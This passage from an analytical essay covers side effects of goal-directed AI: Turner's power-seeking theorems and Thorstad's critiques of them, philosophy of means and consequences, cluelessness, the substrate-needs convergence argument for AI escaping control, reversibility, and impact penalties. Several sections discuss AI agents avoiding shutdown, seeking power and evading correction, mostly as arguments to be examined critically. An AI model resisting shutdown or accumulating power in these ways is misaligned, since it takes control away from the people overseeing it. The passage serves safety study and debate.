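- Goal pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

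Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people seek some money, few rob banks, and very few try to rule the world. Showing that power is useful to an agent therefore does not establish whether the agent will seek it, or how much harm it would accept to get it.

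Pursuing a goal is enough to produce side effects. A delivery robot that recharges at every socket it passes is collecting resources nobody told it to, and it might inconvenience someone who needs the socket. Such habits lead to catastrophe only if the third claim, which is much stronger, is also true.

An agent can also keep pursuing a means that no longer serves its end. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022) with an agent that had learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and he expects broader training to make these mistakes rarer.

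### The power-seeking theorem

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. In Thorstad's simplified version of their model, the world has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another. The agent receives a reward *R*(*s*) for being in state *s*. A discount rate γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes a reward *t* steps away count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. The power of a state is

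Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the total discounted reward the agent would get by acting optimally from *s*, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state thus has more power if an agent in it can better achieve, on average, the goals it might have. Attainable utility preservation, a type of impact penalty, draws on a similar idea.

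Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a lobby. From the lobby it can stay where it is or go into either of two rooms, which it can never leave. The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 are assigned at random, one to each of the four states: off, the lobby and the two rooms. The power of being off is the average reward, 1.5. The power of the lobby is the average of the best reward among the lobby and the two rooms. This best reward is 3 in three-quarters of the assignments and 2 in the rest, so the average is 2.75.

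The theorems replace this arithmetic with a comparison between possible futures. The only future open from "off" is staying off. Swapping the labels "off" and "lobby" turns this into staying in the lobby, so the futures open from the lobby contain a copy of the one open from "off". Turner and colleagues prove that whenever the futures from *s* contain a copy of those from *s*′, *s* has at least as much power as *s*′ on most reward functions. "Most" here means that if we take any finite set of reward functions the agent might have, with a probability for each, and rearrange the rewards among the states in every possible way, *s* has more power in at least as many cases as *s*′ does.

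A second theorem covers two actions that lead to separate regions the agent cannot reach in any other way. If the futures in one region contain a copy of those in the other, entering the region with more futures is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as entering the other. In the lobby example, there are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. If γ is above two-thirds, switching off is optimal only in the 6 assignments that give "off" the highest reward, and entering the lobby is optimal in the other 18.

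The theorems concern agents that act optimally in a finite world, and they are based on counting possible reward functions, regardless of which ones designers choose or training produces. They support the claim that optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, for discount rates close to 1, such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

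### What the critics of the theorem dispute

Thorstad first objects to the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering people. An agent has power in Turner and colleagues' sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to help humanity or save the whales. In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve options. But Thorstad reports that Gallow argues disempowering humans might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to deal with. Gallow adds that a tendency to keep options open is not a tendency to make them as secure as possible. He concludes that showing agents will seek power in a troubling way requires further assumptions about what they want.

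Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent could enter but never leave. With enough of these states, the second theorem favours entering. In the lobby example, four connected Dreamland states would outnumber the lobby and its two rooms, so with seven different rewards the best one would be in Dreamland in four deals out of seven. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, designers could easily remove the danger by adding such states. But if a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict whether it would accept being switched off.

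Rearranging rewards may also be poor evidence about a real agent's values. Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Some rearrangement swaps the two numbers, but this does not show that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options makes many more rearrangements favour crime, but it does not make him more likely to commit one. The model leaves out how training shapes an agent's values, which is what matters for a trained agent.

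These objections seriously weaken predictions that rest on counting reward functions, but they don't affect the simpler argument that a robot cannot deliver coffee while it is switched off. Anyone who knows the robot's goal can see that it has to keep running, without considering the other goals it might have had. How far it would go to keep running depends on what else it values and what other actions it can take.

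Thorstad writes that an agent would accept catastrophe only if it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment or valued its other goals enough to outweigh it. A reward function could leave out disempowerment, as Alice's left out the vases. Thorstad replies that advanced systems need not receive their goals as crude formulas, because language models already show a good understanding of morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence of understanding, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do while carrying out a task. A system can also know about a harm without giving it any weight in its decisions, like a robot that foresees the broken vase.

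### The means and their other properties

The carpet wears because things keep their own properties when someone uses them. This has nothing to do with power or self-preservation. The wood in a bed can still burn or rot, as Fourie notes, and it burns because it is wood, whatever the carpenter's purpose.

Hegel's *Science of Logic* starts its account of purposes from the idea that they are carried out through causes. Hegel describes a means as an external object that is indifferent to the end it serves and could be replaced by another. This indifference allows the end to be achieved through an object that does the work and wears out in its place, which Hegel calls "the cunning of reason". He considers the plough more honourable than the enjoyments it provides because it outlasts them. He holds that people have power over nature through their tools but remain subject to it in their ends.

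Finished products wear out too. A house's stones and beams serve their purpose only by bearing pressure and withstanding air, light and water, and a clock's wheels only by turning against friction. Hegel concludes that such things fulfil their purpose by being "used and worn away". This comes close to a pure case of a structural side effect, because a builder can choose a stronger beam but not one that holds something up without bearing pressure.

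Scholz (2022), in *Teleology and Basic Actions*, reads the three stages of Hegel's chapter (the subjective purpose, the means and the realised purpose) through modern theories of action, though he adds that the chapter is about more than action. The purpose corresponds to an intention. The means corresponds to a basic action, something an agent does directly, such as moving an arm. The realised purpose corresponds to the resulting event and its causal relations with other events. On this reading, anything else people call an action is a further description of the event that the basic action produced.

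"Turning its wheels", "delivering the box" and "breaking the vase" may all describe the robot's same trip across the room. Nobody can remove the breakage and leave the trip otherwise unchanged, so the robot has to make a different trip to avoid breaking the vase.

### Planning backwards and acting forwards

The German philosopher Nicolai Hartmann (1882–1950) divided purposive action into three steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolai Hartmann* calls the "finalistic nexus":

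1. A person sets an end, anticipating something that does not yet exist.
2. The person reasons back from the end to the means that would bring it about, then to the means of getting that, until the chain reaches a first step.
3. The person carries out the chain of means, which now runs forwards through real causes until it produces the end.

Someone who wants tea thinks back from the tea to hot water, from hot water to the kettle, and from the kettle to its switch. When they press the switch, the kettle heats the water, but it also steams up the window, adds to the electricity bill and perhaps wakes the baby. To make the plan, they only had to work out what would produce each thing they needed, but each cause produces all its effects, not just the one they chose it for.

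Scanziani (2019) explains in *Das teleologische Denken bei Nicolai Hartmann* that, for Hartmann, the third step takes place outside the mind and is a causal process like any other. An observer who saw only the chain of causes could not tell whether someone had selected them as means or they had merely come together. Causes are "blind" in what they bring about, but nobody could choose one as a means if causes were not also regular.

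The same regularity makes many side effects predictable. A person who can rely on a kettle to boil water can also expect steam. If they are surprised when the window mists up, they were probably thinking about tea, and could have predicted the mist by briefly considering how kettles work.

Hartmann held that purposes exist only where there is consciousness, since only a conscious mind can look ahead and choose means for a future end. The explanation of side effects does not depend on this claim, because an AI system's outputs act on the world through ordinary causes, which have multiple effects whether or not anything conscious selected them.

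The Hungarian Marxist philosopher György Lukács gives a reason to expect gaps in people's knowledge of these branches. Menozzi (2022), in *Reading Hegel after Marx*, traces his account of labour to a passage in which Karl Marx says that a bee may build better than many architects, but even the worst architect first imagines the building. Lukács argued that work begins with setting a goal of this kind, and that purposes enter the causal world only through human labour. To achieve their goals, workers have to learn how natural causes operate. According to Lukács, how much people know about cause and effect therefore depends on the goals they set in their work.

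People probably know most about the effects they have had reason to use. A potter soon learns what a lead glaze does in the kiln, because the finish of the pot depends on it, but may take much longer to learn what the lead does to people who eat from the pot. The glaze continues to have effects after the pot is finished, when the potter no longer has the purpose that led them to study it. Side effects can therefore be regular enough to predict and still go unnoticed for a long time.

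Lukács's critics have mostly objected to his account of purpose in history. Michalis Skomvoulis argues that his early treatment of labour relies on a dogmatic Marxism, in which the priority of productive forces automatically determines whether a theory is rational. Ernst Bloch, writing in 1962, asked what should become of the parts of Hegel that do not lead to Marx, and thought they might hold possibilities Marxists had not yet considered. Menozzi objects that Lukács wavers between treating a purpose as a possible future that people imagine and work for and treating it as a result that history is bound to reach.

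Menozzi's complaint is also relevant to side effects. If everything that happens is a stage on the way to a fixed end, the difference between what people aimed at and what they brought about no longer matters, and the term "side effect" has little meaning. The concept of a side effect requires agents who can fail, or who can succeed and also cause something else.

### Which consequences belong to the agent

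Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* discusses responsibility for unintended results. Hegel writes that once an action enters the outside world, it becomes "the prey of external forces", which carry it on to distant consequences quite unlike its aim. The agent may therefore refuse responsibility for every consequence except the first, because only the first was part of the purpose. Hegel gives Oedipus as an example of an agent who did not know what he was doing. Oedipus killed his father without recognising him, so in Hegel's view nobody can accuse him of parricide.

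In the next section Hegel seems to take much of this back. An arsonist directly sets fire to only a small piece of wood, but if the fire spreads further than intended, Hegel does not accept bad luck as an excuse. He quotes "A flung stone is the devil's" and adds that to act is to expose oneself to bad luck.

The two passages fit together if agents are responsible for the kind of action they perform. A thinking person who lights a fire has to know that fire spreads, even if they can't say which houses will burn. A murderer directly injures one part of a body but attacks a life. Agents can disown only the consequences that chance adds from outside. Hegel admits that nobody can draw this line exactly. He therefore rejects both the rule that people should ignore consequences and the rule that they should judge actions by consequences alone.

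This suggests a modest standard of foresight for side effects. A designer who knows that driving a heavy box through a crowded room tends to break vases cannot call the breakage a freak accident, even if nobody could have predicted which vase would fall. If the robot's noise made a neighbour look up and notice a gas leak in time, that would be much more like the meeting at the market.

Hegel also considers damage caused by a person's possessions. He holds the owner answerable for it to some extent, even though it is not the owner's own doing, depending on how far the owner could control and supervise the thing. This rule suits robot owners fairly well, and it can be applied without deciding whether the robot itself is responsible for anything.

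### From further effects to harmful ones

Every action in the physical world changes more than it aims to change, because the means used to achieve a goal have properties besides the ones that serve it. These further changes need not be harmful, unforeseeable or large, as with the air a robot displaces when it moves.

The fact that an agent acts through causes doesn't determine how harmful its side effects will be. Friction in a clock is unavoidable, but clockmakers expect it, it acts slowly, and it mostly damages the clock itself. A lit match is an equally ordinary cause, and it can burn down a street. The difference depends on whether the effect fades or spreads, and whether anyone depends on the things in its way.

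The argument also fails to show that any particular side effect is unavoidable. An effect is unavoidable, short of giving up the end, only if every means of achieving that end produces it. The argument shows only that every means has some further effect, and it does not follow that they all share one, just as the fact that everyone has a mother does not imply that one woman is everyone's mother.

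The robot that delivers coffee across a lawn shows the difference:

| Means | Some further effects |
|---|---|
| Driving across the grass | Crushed ants, flattened grass, waste heat |
| Flying | Noise, waste heat |
| Driving round by the path | Worn tyres, waste heat |

Every row lists side effects, but only waste heat appears in all three, and the heat from one small robot is unlikely to bother anyone.

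A task may also make each particular harm avoidable without making all harm avoidable. Suppose the drone frightened nesting birds and the path led through a crowd of small children. Using the drone would avoid the children, and using the path would avoid the birds, but avoiding both harms would leave the person without coffee. Whether a task is like this depends on the means available for it, and no general argument about causes can settle this.

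Asking an AI to act quickly limits the means it can use. Thorstad quotes an example from Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living human, because this is the fastest way to test its drugs. Many research programmes might cure cancer, but usually only one is the fastest, so "as quickly as possible" reduces *M* to a single means and makes all of its side effects unavoidable. An agent that maximises its reward has much the same problem however the request is worded, because it rejects every means that earns even slightly less than the best. An agent that accepted any means that was good enough would have more ways to avoid harm.

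Alternatives help only if the agent has a reason to prefer the less harmful one and knows enough to identify it. The robot in the vase room had a safe route but did not take it, because its reward penalized only lost time.

### Shorter horizons

Fourie's suggestion of shorter planning horizons targets instrumental goals more directly. In the lobby example, an agent with a γ above 0 but below one-third gives later rewards so little weight that the two further rooms no longer give it enough reason to stay on. It picks whichever of the lobby and "off" has the higher reward, so it enters the lobby in 12 of the 24 deals and switches itself off in the other 12. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappears, without a tendency to seek it taking its place. Similarly, a robot that plans only for the next minute has little reason to hoard electricity for next year.

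A short horizon limits what the agent plans for, but not how long the effects of its actions last. A fire keeps spreading after the period the arsonist had in mind. Heavy discounting also weakens any penalty that arrives late. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, harm that occurs 50 steps later counts for only about 0.5% of its full weight, so the agent would almost ignore it even if the reward function penalized it. The designer could instead apply the penalty when the agent acts, but then someone has to predict the harm.

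Some goals also take a long time to achieve. A system that never plans more than an hour ahead cannot organise the building of a house. People could divide the work into short tasks and give the system one at a time, but they would then have to work out the combined effects of the tasks themselves.

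## Limits of foresight: ignorance, chance and other agents

A robot could still break a vase even if its objective covers everything its user cares about, with the right weights, and it estimates the risks correctly. Suppose the shortest delivery route passes a shelf with a vase on it, and a detour takes 1 extra unit of the user's time. The vase is worth 100 of these units, and the robot's vibration has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shaking it off the shelf. The expected loss from passing the shelf is 0.1 units, less than the 1 unit lost by taking the detour, so the robot should take the short route, even though it will break about one vase over a thousand trips.

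If one of the shelf's brackets is loose and the robot does not know it, the estimate will also be wrong, and the robot will break more vases. This can happen even with a complete objective, which specifies how bad a broken vase is but not which routes will break one.

### Where unanticipated consequences come from

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), listed five sources of consequences that people fail to anticipate:

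- Ignorance. People brought cane toads to Australia to control pests in the sugar cane. The toads failed to do so and became a pest themselves.
- Error, including the habit of repeating what worked before. The CoinRun agent kept running to the right-hand end of the level after researchers had moved the coin.
- Immediate interests that outweigh long-term ones. An irrigation scheme may improve the next few harvests while salt builds up in the soil and spoils later ones.
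- Basic values that require or forbid an action whatever its long-term results. A community that values hard work and thrift may grow rich, and its wealth may then weaken the thrift.
- Self-defeating prophecy. Officials predict that a reservoir will run dry, people save water because of the warning, and the reservoir stays full.

Merton thought that no general statement about whether social planning can work was justified, for or against.

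Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, divides the causes of unintended consequences by how much anyone could have done about them. Lack of due care means developers or users could have foreseen an effect but did not try hard enough. Epistemic ignorance means they could not reasonably have foreseen it. Indeterminacy means the result depends on events or choices that have not yet happened when they act and that they do not control.

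The two lists sort roughly as follows into contingent and structural side effects.

| Source | Contingent or structural? |
|---|---|
| Lack of due care (van de Poel) | Contingent |
| Error (Merton) | Contingent, if someone could have checked that the old habit still fitted |
| Immediate interests (Merton) | Contingent, since the agent could have given later effects more weight |
| Basic values (Merton) | Contingent if people would give up the value, structural if it is part of what they want |
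| Ignorance (Merton) | Contingent if someone could have found out |
| Epistemic ignorance (van de Poel) | Structural when the agent acts, though later knowledge may change this |
| Self-defeating prophecy (Merton) | Often structural when the forecast is public |
| Indeterminacy (van de Poel) | Structural |

Ignorance is the hardest of these limits to classify as structural or contingent. Poisoning from a lead glaze is contingent in that better knowledge would have prevented it, but the first potters to use lead may have had no way of getting that knowledge. Once potters know that lead is poisonous, any further poisoning is due to lack of care. The same effect can therefore be structural for one generation and contingent for the next. People will probably always be ignorant of something, although there may be no particular fact that they can never learn.

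Van de Poel argues that AI systems are more prone than older technology to epistemic ignorance and indeterminacy. They can change their behaviour without human intervention, respond to their surroundings and adapt to what they encounter. How such a system behaves after a year therefore depends on its history as well as its design, especially if it keeps learning in use. A system that stays fixed after training is easier to test, but it can still encounter situations that nobody tested.

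### Small errors that grow

Some ignorance persists because measurements are never exact. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different results, a property known as sensitivity to initial conditions. Suppose a forecaster measures the state of the atmosphere with an error of one thousandth of its normal range of variation, and the error doubles every day. After *t* days the error is

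ε · 2ᵗ,

where ε is the error at the start. It reaches full size, at which point the forecast is no better than a guess, when *t* = log₂(1/ε). For an error of one thousandth this takes about ten days, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

A measurement a thousand times better starts with an error of one millionth, which reaches full size in about twenty days. This extends the forecast by only ten days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only ten more. A forecast for a hundred days ahead would need a starting error of less than one part in 10³⁰. Errors in the real world grow less regularly than this, but wherever they grow by a constant daily factor, each extra day of foresight requires dividing the starting error by that factor again.

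Chaos limits the prediction of details much more than prediction in general. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular afternoon next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than in January. Similarly, a robot that pushes a vase off a table can predict that it will break without predicting where each piece will land. Many errors about starting conditions also shrink over time. A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it started.

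Sensitivity to initial conditions does not make harm more likely than benefit. If a robot's fan could eventually cause a hurricane, it could equally prevent one. But this sensitivity does make it hard to say what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, which is a problem for the baselines that impact penalties use.

### Other agents' choices

People also limit foresight because they can respond to predictions. Publishing a weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but if a navigation app announces that a bridge is empty, drivers may fill it. Measuring the traffic more accurately would not remove the problem, because the announcement itself changes the traffic.

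A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people respond to a forecast. Suppose a town has 100 drivers, and 100 − *n* of them choose the bridge when the app predicts *n* cars there. A prediction of 20 brings 80 cars, but a prediction of 50 brings 50 and so comes true. To find this number, the app's designers have to know how drivers react, and the drivers must not change their habits once they learn how the app works. If some drivers want to prove the app wrong, there may be no public prediction that comes true.

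Other agents may also not have decided yet what they will do. A company that releases a general-purpose AI system can't find out how future users plan to use it if they haven't made plans. Philosophers have long disputed, in debates about free will, whether such choices are undetermined or merely unknown, and van de Poel leaves a similar question about the evolution of AI systems undecided. The answer makes little practical difference to the designer, who has to decide without the information either way.

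Unlike with the weather, designers can ask people what they intend to do, warn them, make agreements with them or limit what they can do with a product. In van de Poel's example, a chain saw runs only while the user presses the rear handle and a lock-out switch above it. This makes it much harder to saw off a hand by accident, and the designer does not need to predict how each user will hold the saw.

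### Whether unforeseeable effects matter to a choice

If an action has consequences for centuries and nobody can foresee most of them, choosing by consequences may seem pointless. James Lenman argued something close to this in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). His target was the theory that the right action is the one with the best actual consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out the argument in steps:

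1. Many actions affect which people will be born, either directly or by leading to other actions that do.
2. Such actions have enormous consequences that nobody can trace, and the foreseeable ones are a drop in the ocean.
3. If rightness depends on all the actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether an action is right. We could not even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.
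4. We can tell that he did, so the theory is false.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) accepts much of the second step. If she stops to help an old lady across the road, she delays both of them, and they then delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is very likely to change which child they conceive. The action is then partly responsible for the difference between what this child does and what the other would have done. Greaves therefore rejects the idea that effects fade with time like ripples on a pond.

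She also rejects the idea that good and bad effects cancel out in practice. Imagine that helping the old lady does 1 unit of good and has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit, independently of the rest. These effects total zero on average, but the typical size of the total is about 80, since it grows with the square root of the number of effects. Helping therefore has only about a 50.4 per cent chance of turning out better overall than not helping.

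The expected value of helping is still 1. Greaves says that for any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If the two stories are equally likely, their effects on the expected value cancel out. Someone who chooses by expected consequences can therefore ignore such effects, even though they will probably determine which choice turns out better.

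This defence relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and its unrestricted form leads to contradictions. If someone takes a book from an unfamiliar shelf, the chance that it is red could be one half, because it is either red or not, or one in five, because it might be red, green, blue, yellow or some other colour. Greaves answers that only a restricted version can be true, and that this version clearly applies to pairs of stories that mirror each other exactly. She adds that medical statistics usually relies on similar assumptions, so rejecting them all would leave a patient no grounds for trusting test results. This seems right, although she admits that nobody has yet stated the correct restriction.

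### Effects that do not cancel in expectation

Indifference does not help when there are real but conflicting reasons to expect good and bad long-term effects. Greaves calls this "complex" cluelessness. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Nets save children's lives, which also changes the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves finds the same problem in choosing a national policy, a career or a diet.

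The distinction also applies to AI systems. The possibility that a robot's movements might eventually cause a hurricane gives it no reason to stand still. But a government deciding whether to give every pupil an AI tutor has some reason to expect pupils to learn more and some reason to expect them to get less practice thinking for themselves. It cannot dismiss either effect by imagining an opposite one.

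Greaves explores the idea that a person in this position should use a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Suppose that one reasonable assignment gives the tutor an expected value of +10 and another gives it −5, with doing nothing at 0. She compares three rules:

- A liberal rule permits an action unless some alternative is better on every assignment. It permits both introducing the tutor and doing nothing.
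- A restrictive rule permits an action only if no alternative is better on any assignment. It permits neither.
- A third rule makes it indeterminate whether either action is permissible.

She does not settle on one rule, but a designer who builds an agent to choose under this kind of uncertainty would have to. The restrictive rule could forbid every option the agent has, including doing nothing.

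Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is more troubling than she believes. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) takes the opposite view, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences and that people can follow them without tracing what each action leads to. A reply that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that what matters is a separate question from whether anyone can reliably track it. Hajek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, considers the foundations of objective consequentialism doubtful, which he thinks is a far worse problem than cluelessness. One way he examines of rescuing the theory is to count only short-term consequences, described in fairly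 general terms.

Another response is to stop counting distant effects as consequences of the action. People often treat a causal chain as broken when someone else makes a voluntary choice, so on this view a shop that sells a steak knife does not cause a stabbing committed with it. One objection, from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that this fits poorly with other judgments. For example, the reasons for giving to famine relief do not seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine. A designer who ignored every harm that depended on another person's decision would ignore most foreseeable misuse.

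### The argument from substrate-needs convergence

Some writers on AI safety go much further and argue that a sufficiently advanced AI would eventually destroy all biological life, even if it started with good goals. They call the theory substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material that a system consists of. The argument concerns AI that can sustain itself and outperform people at most valuable work, and it runs roughly as follows:

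1. Such an AI has many artificial components, which learn different things in different places and affect one another.
2. No control system can predict everything these components will do, or everything that will follow from it.
3. Some unforeseen effects change the components. Variants that are better at surviving and spreading become more common, even if nobody intended this.
4. Holding the components to their original goals against this constant selection takes more control than any system can have.
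5. Artificial components need different conditions from living things, so as they grow they make the world uninhabitable for life.

The second premise rests on a limit to modelling. A complete model of the world would have to include the computer that runs the model. A simplified model leaves things out, and in a chaotic world the resulting errors can grow. Proponents add that engineers usually focus on a narrow part of what their inventions do. Aircraft designers have become good at preventing crashes but put much less effort into controlling the effects of air travel on society. The plough increased food production, but it also helped bring about dense populations, concentrated wealth and large-scale war. These changes created new demands, which shaped later inventions.

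Most critics of the theory dispute its fourth premise, which concerns the limits of correction. They argue that engineers already run complicated systems with low failure rates, that the remaining failures don't necessarily build on one another, and that a more capable AI should do better still. An AI could also act cautiously, notice unwanted effects and counteract them. This does not require a complete model, just as a thermostat can keep a room warm without predicting the weather. Proponents reply that feedback works against random errors, whereas selection keeps favouring growth, including any that gets through weaknesses in the controls.

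Selection is less automatic than this reply implies. Changes accumulate only if variants pass on their differences, and designers can check copies for errors or prevent components from copying themselves. People could still select systems, for example by making more copies of whichever ones earn the most money, but laws and buyers can also influence which systems are copied.

Controls don't have to be perfect to hold back harmful variants, either. If the variants multiply by *r* in each period and checks remove a fraction *c* of them, their number falls whenever

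*r*(1 − *c*) < 1.

If side effects double each time, checks that remove more than half of them are enough to keep them from growing. The premise that the required control always exceeds the available control has not been tested, because nobody has measured either quantity.

A proponent could answer that a single variant might disable the checks. If the chance of this were 1 per cent every year, the system would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. But if the risk were 1 per cent in the first year and improvements halved it every year after that, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent forever. Disaster becomes certain only if the risk cannot keep falling fast enough, and a proponent would have to argue separately that it cannot.

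Another objection is that the same reasoning would show that humanity must destroy itself, since people also cause effects they cannot foresee and often profit from damaging what they share. Proponents answer that people have a reason to preserve the living world because they depend on it for survival, while an AI with an artificial substrate would not. This difference makes a failure of control more dangerous, but it doesn't show that control will fail.

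The claim that no control system can foresee and correct every effect is well supported, but it does not imply that the uncorrected effects must grow or that they must favour machines over living things. Proponents want developers to prove that a system is safe before building it. This policy depends less on those two further claims, because it would be reasonable even if the risk were far from certain.

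### Keeping mistakes correctable

Van de Poel also accepts that nobody can prevent every unintended consequence, but he does not conclude that people should never build such systems. He wants people to be able to correct an AI system as it changes. He proposes "meta-values", such as reversibility, transparency, accountability and adaptability, which govern how a system may develop rather than what it should do in a particular task. People would monitor the system, store earlier versions and restore one if the system developed badly. They would also need to understand how it had changed, to prevent the same thing from happening again.

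Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices that it has gone wrong. Suppose a robot puts up a shelf worth 10 units, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the shelf blocks an air vent and does 50 units of damage instead. If the robot glues the shelf, the expected value is 4. If it uses screws, and someone always spots the problem at once and removes the shelf, limiting the total loss to 5, the expected value is 8.5. If people notice only half of such mistakes, the expected value falls to 6.25, which halves the advantage of screws over glue.

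Van de Poel asks only that the development of the system be reversible. He considers it unrealistic to demand that every consequence be reversible. Restoring last week's version of an AI system will not mend a broken vase or recall a message that someone has already read, and recovery tools for agents have the same limit.

For this reason he wants to introduce AI gradually, as an experiment on society, with rules and institutions that make the experiment responsible. A small trial exposes fewer people to an unknown fault, but it may also miss the fault. If a robot makes 3,000 independent trips without an accident, its operators can be about 95 per cent confident that the accident rate is below 1 in 1,000, but a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still be quite possible. A harm that takes twenty years to appear will not show up in a one-year trial.

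Some researchers in machine ethics would instead build moral reasoning into AI systems so that the systems could limit their own behaviour. Van de Poel doubts this would work. In 2023 he thought artificial moral intelligence was still very far off, and he argued that even a morally capable system would face ignorance and indeterminacy. He also thinks built-in moral reasoning could add unintended consequences. Drawing on Charles Perrow's work on accidents in high-risk technologies, he argues that attempts to control the environment better tend to produce more complex and more tightly coupled systems, in which a fault in one part quickly affects others.

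His point about ignorance is sound, because a robot with excellent moral judgment would still lack information about the loose bracket. His argument from complexity is weaker. He offers a plausible mechanism but no measurements of systems with and without moral reasoning. Moral reasoning may also prevent more accidents than it causes. If it prevented 60 of every 100 harmful incidents and caused 10 new ones, the total would fall to 50.

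The effect on coupling also depends on what the moral reasoning can do. If it can only pause an action and ask a person, it adds slack to the system, although too many pauses could cause harm in an emergency. Van de Poel's worry is much more convincing if the reasoning can start new actions, such as locking a door or alerting the police, because this creates new ways for things to go wrong.

Complexity also counts against van de Poel's own proposal. He wants designers to build the meta-values into AI systems as constraints that the systems cannot change, and software that stores and restores old versions can fail too. An operator who restores last month's version might bring back a security flaw that someone has since repaired. The better argument for his proposal is that what counts as harm or fairness varies with the situation and may change over time, while the ability to go back to an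 earlier version is useful under almost any view of what went wrong.

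## Penalising impact: the formula, the baseline and the strength

Some harms cannot be undone, so researchers have also tried to make agents change less in the first place. They use impact penalties, also called impact regularisers, which reduce the agent's reward when it changes its environment. The designer does not have to think of vases, sockets and walls separately, because damage to any of them is a change.

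Lindner and colleagues study penalties of the general form

reward(*s*ₜ) = specified reward(*s*ₜ) − λ · *d*(*s*ₜ, *b*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*. The baseline *b*ₜ is the state to compare it with, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure *d* turns the difference between the two states into a number. It could simply count the objects that differ, though better-known measures such as relative reachability and attainable utility preservation compare what an agent could still achieve from each state. The penalty strength λ, which is zero or more, sets how heavily impact counts against the specified reward. It also converts units, since the reward might be in parcels delivered and the deviation in objects moved.

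A penalty is more flexible than a ban. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare an agent that could save time by walking through a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty for breaking something is 5 units of reward, while the short cut earns 1 and the omelette earns 20. The first agent then goes round the vase, and the second still breaks the eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but make the omelette impossible.

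### Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal

The formula goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They were concerned that harmless-sounding goals become dangerous when given to very powerful systems. A system told to filter spam from an account could succeed by shutting down the internet, and one told to cure a woman's cancer could kill her along with the cancer cells. A designer can add conditions, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone, but a more powerful system needs more of them. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed penalising large effects in general, so that the system would filter a few messages and change little else.

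In their version, the system can get fairly close to the maximum specified reward easily, while the penalty has no upper limit. The system therefore cannot keep offsetting a larger impact by earning a larger reward.

Their baseline is a world in which the system was never turned on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine that the "on" signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The system can then estimate what the future would be like if the gas had blocked the signal.

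Measuring the difference between the two worlds is harder, because even an idle computer rearranges particles. One of their suggestions is to describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that switching the system on makes to the probability of any combination of values *V*:

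max over *V* of |P(*V* | on) − P(*V* | off)|

No single fact has to matter much. The hope is that a system could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that a system already in control of the world could set these facts to any values, so the penalty has to stop it before it gains that control.

They also consider measuring impact by how much evidence a later observer would need to tell whether the system had ever run. For example, someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace in any record probably had very little impact. None of these proposals was a working method, and six years later Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still found the concept hard to formalise. Researchers who built working penalties mostly began with small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square and has an explicit action for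 doing nothing.

### Comparing the world with how it started

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began work. If nothing else changes the world, the agent caused any difference from that state. Otherwise, the penalty also covers changes the agent did not cause.

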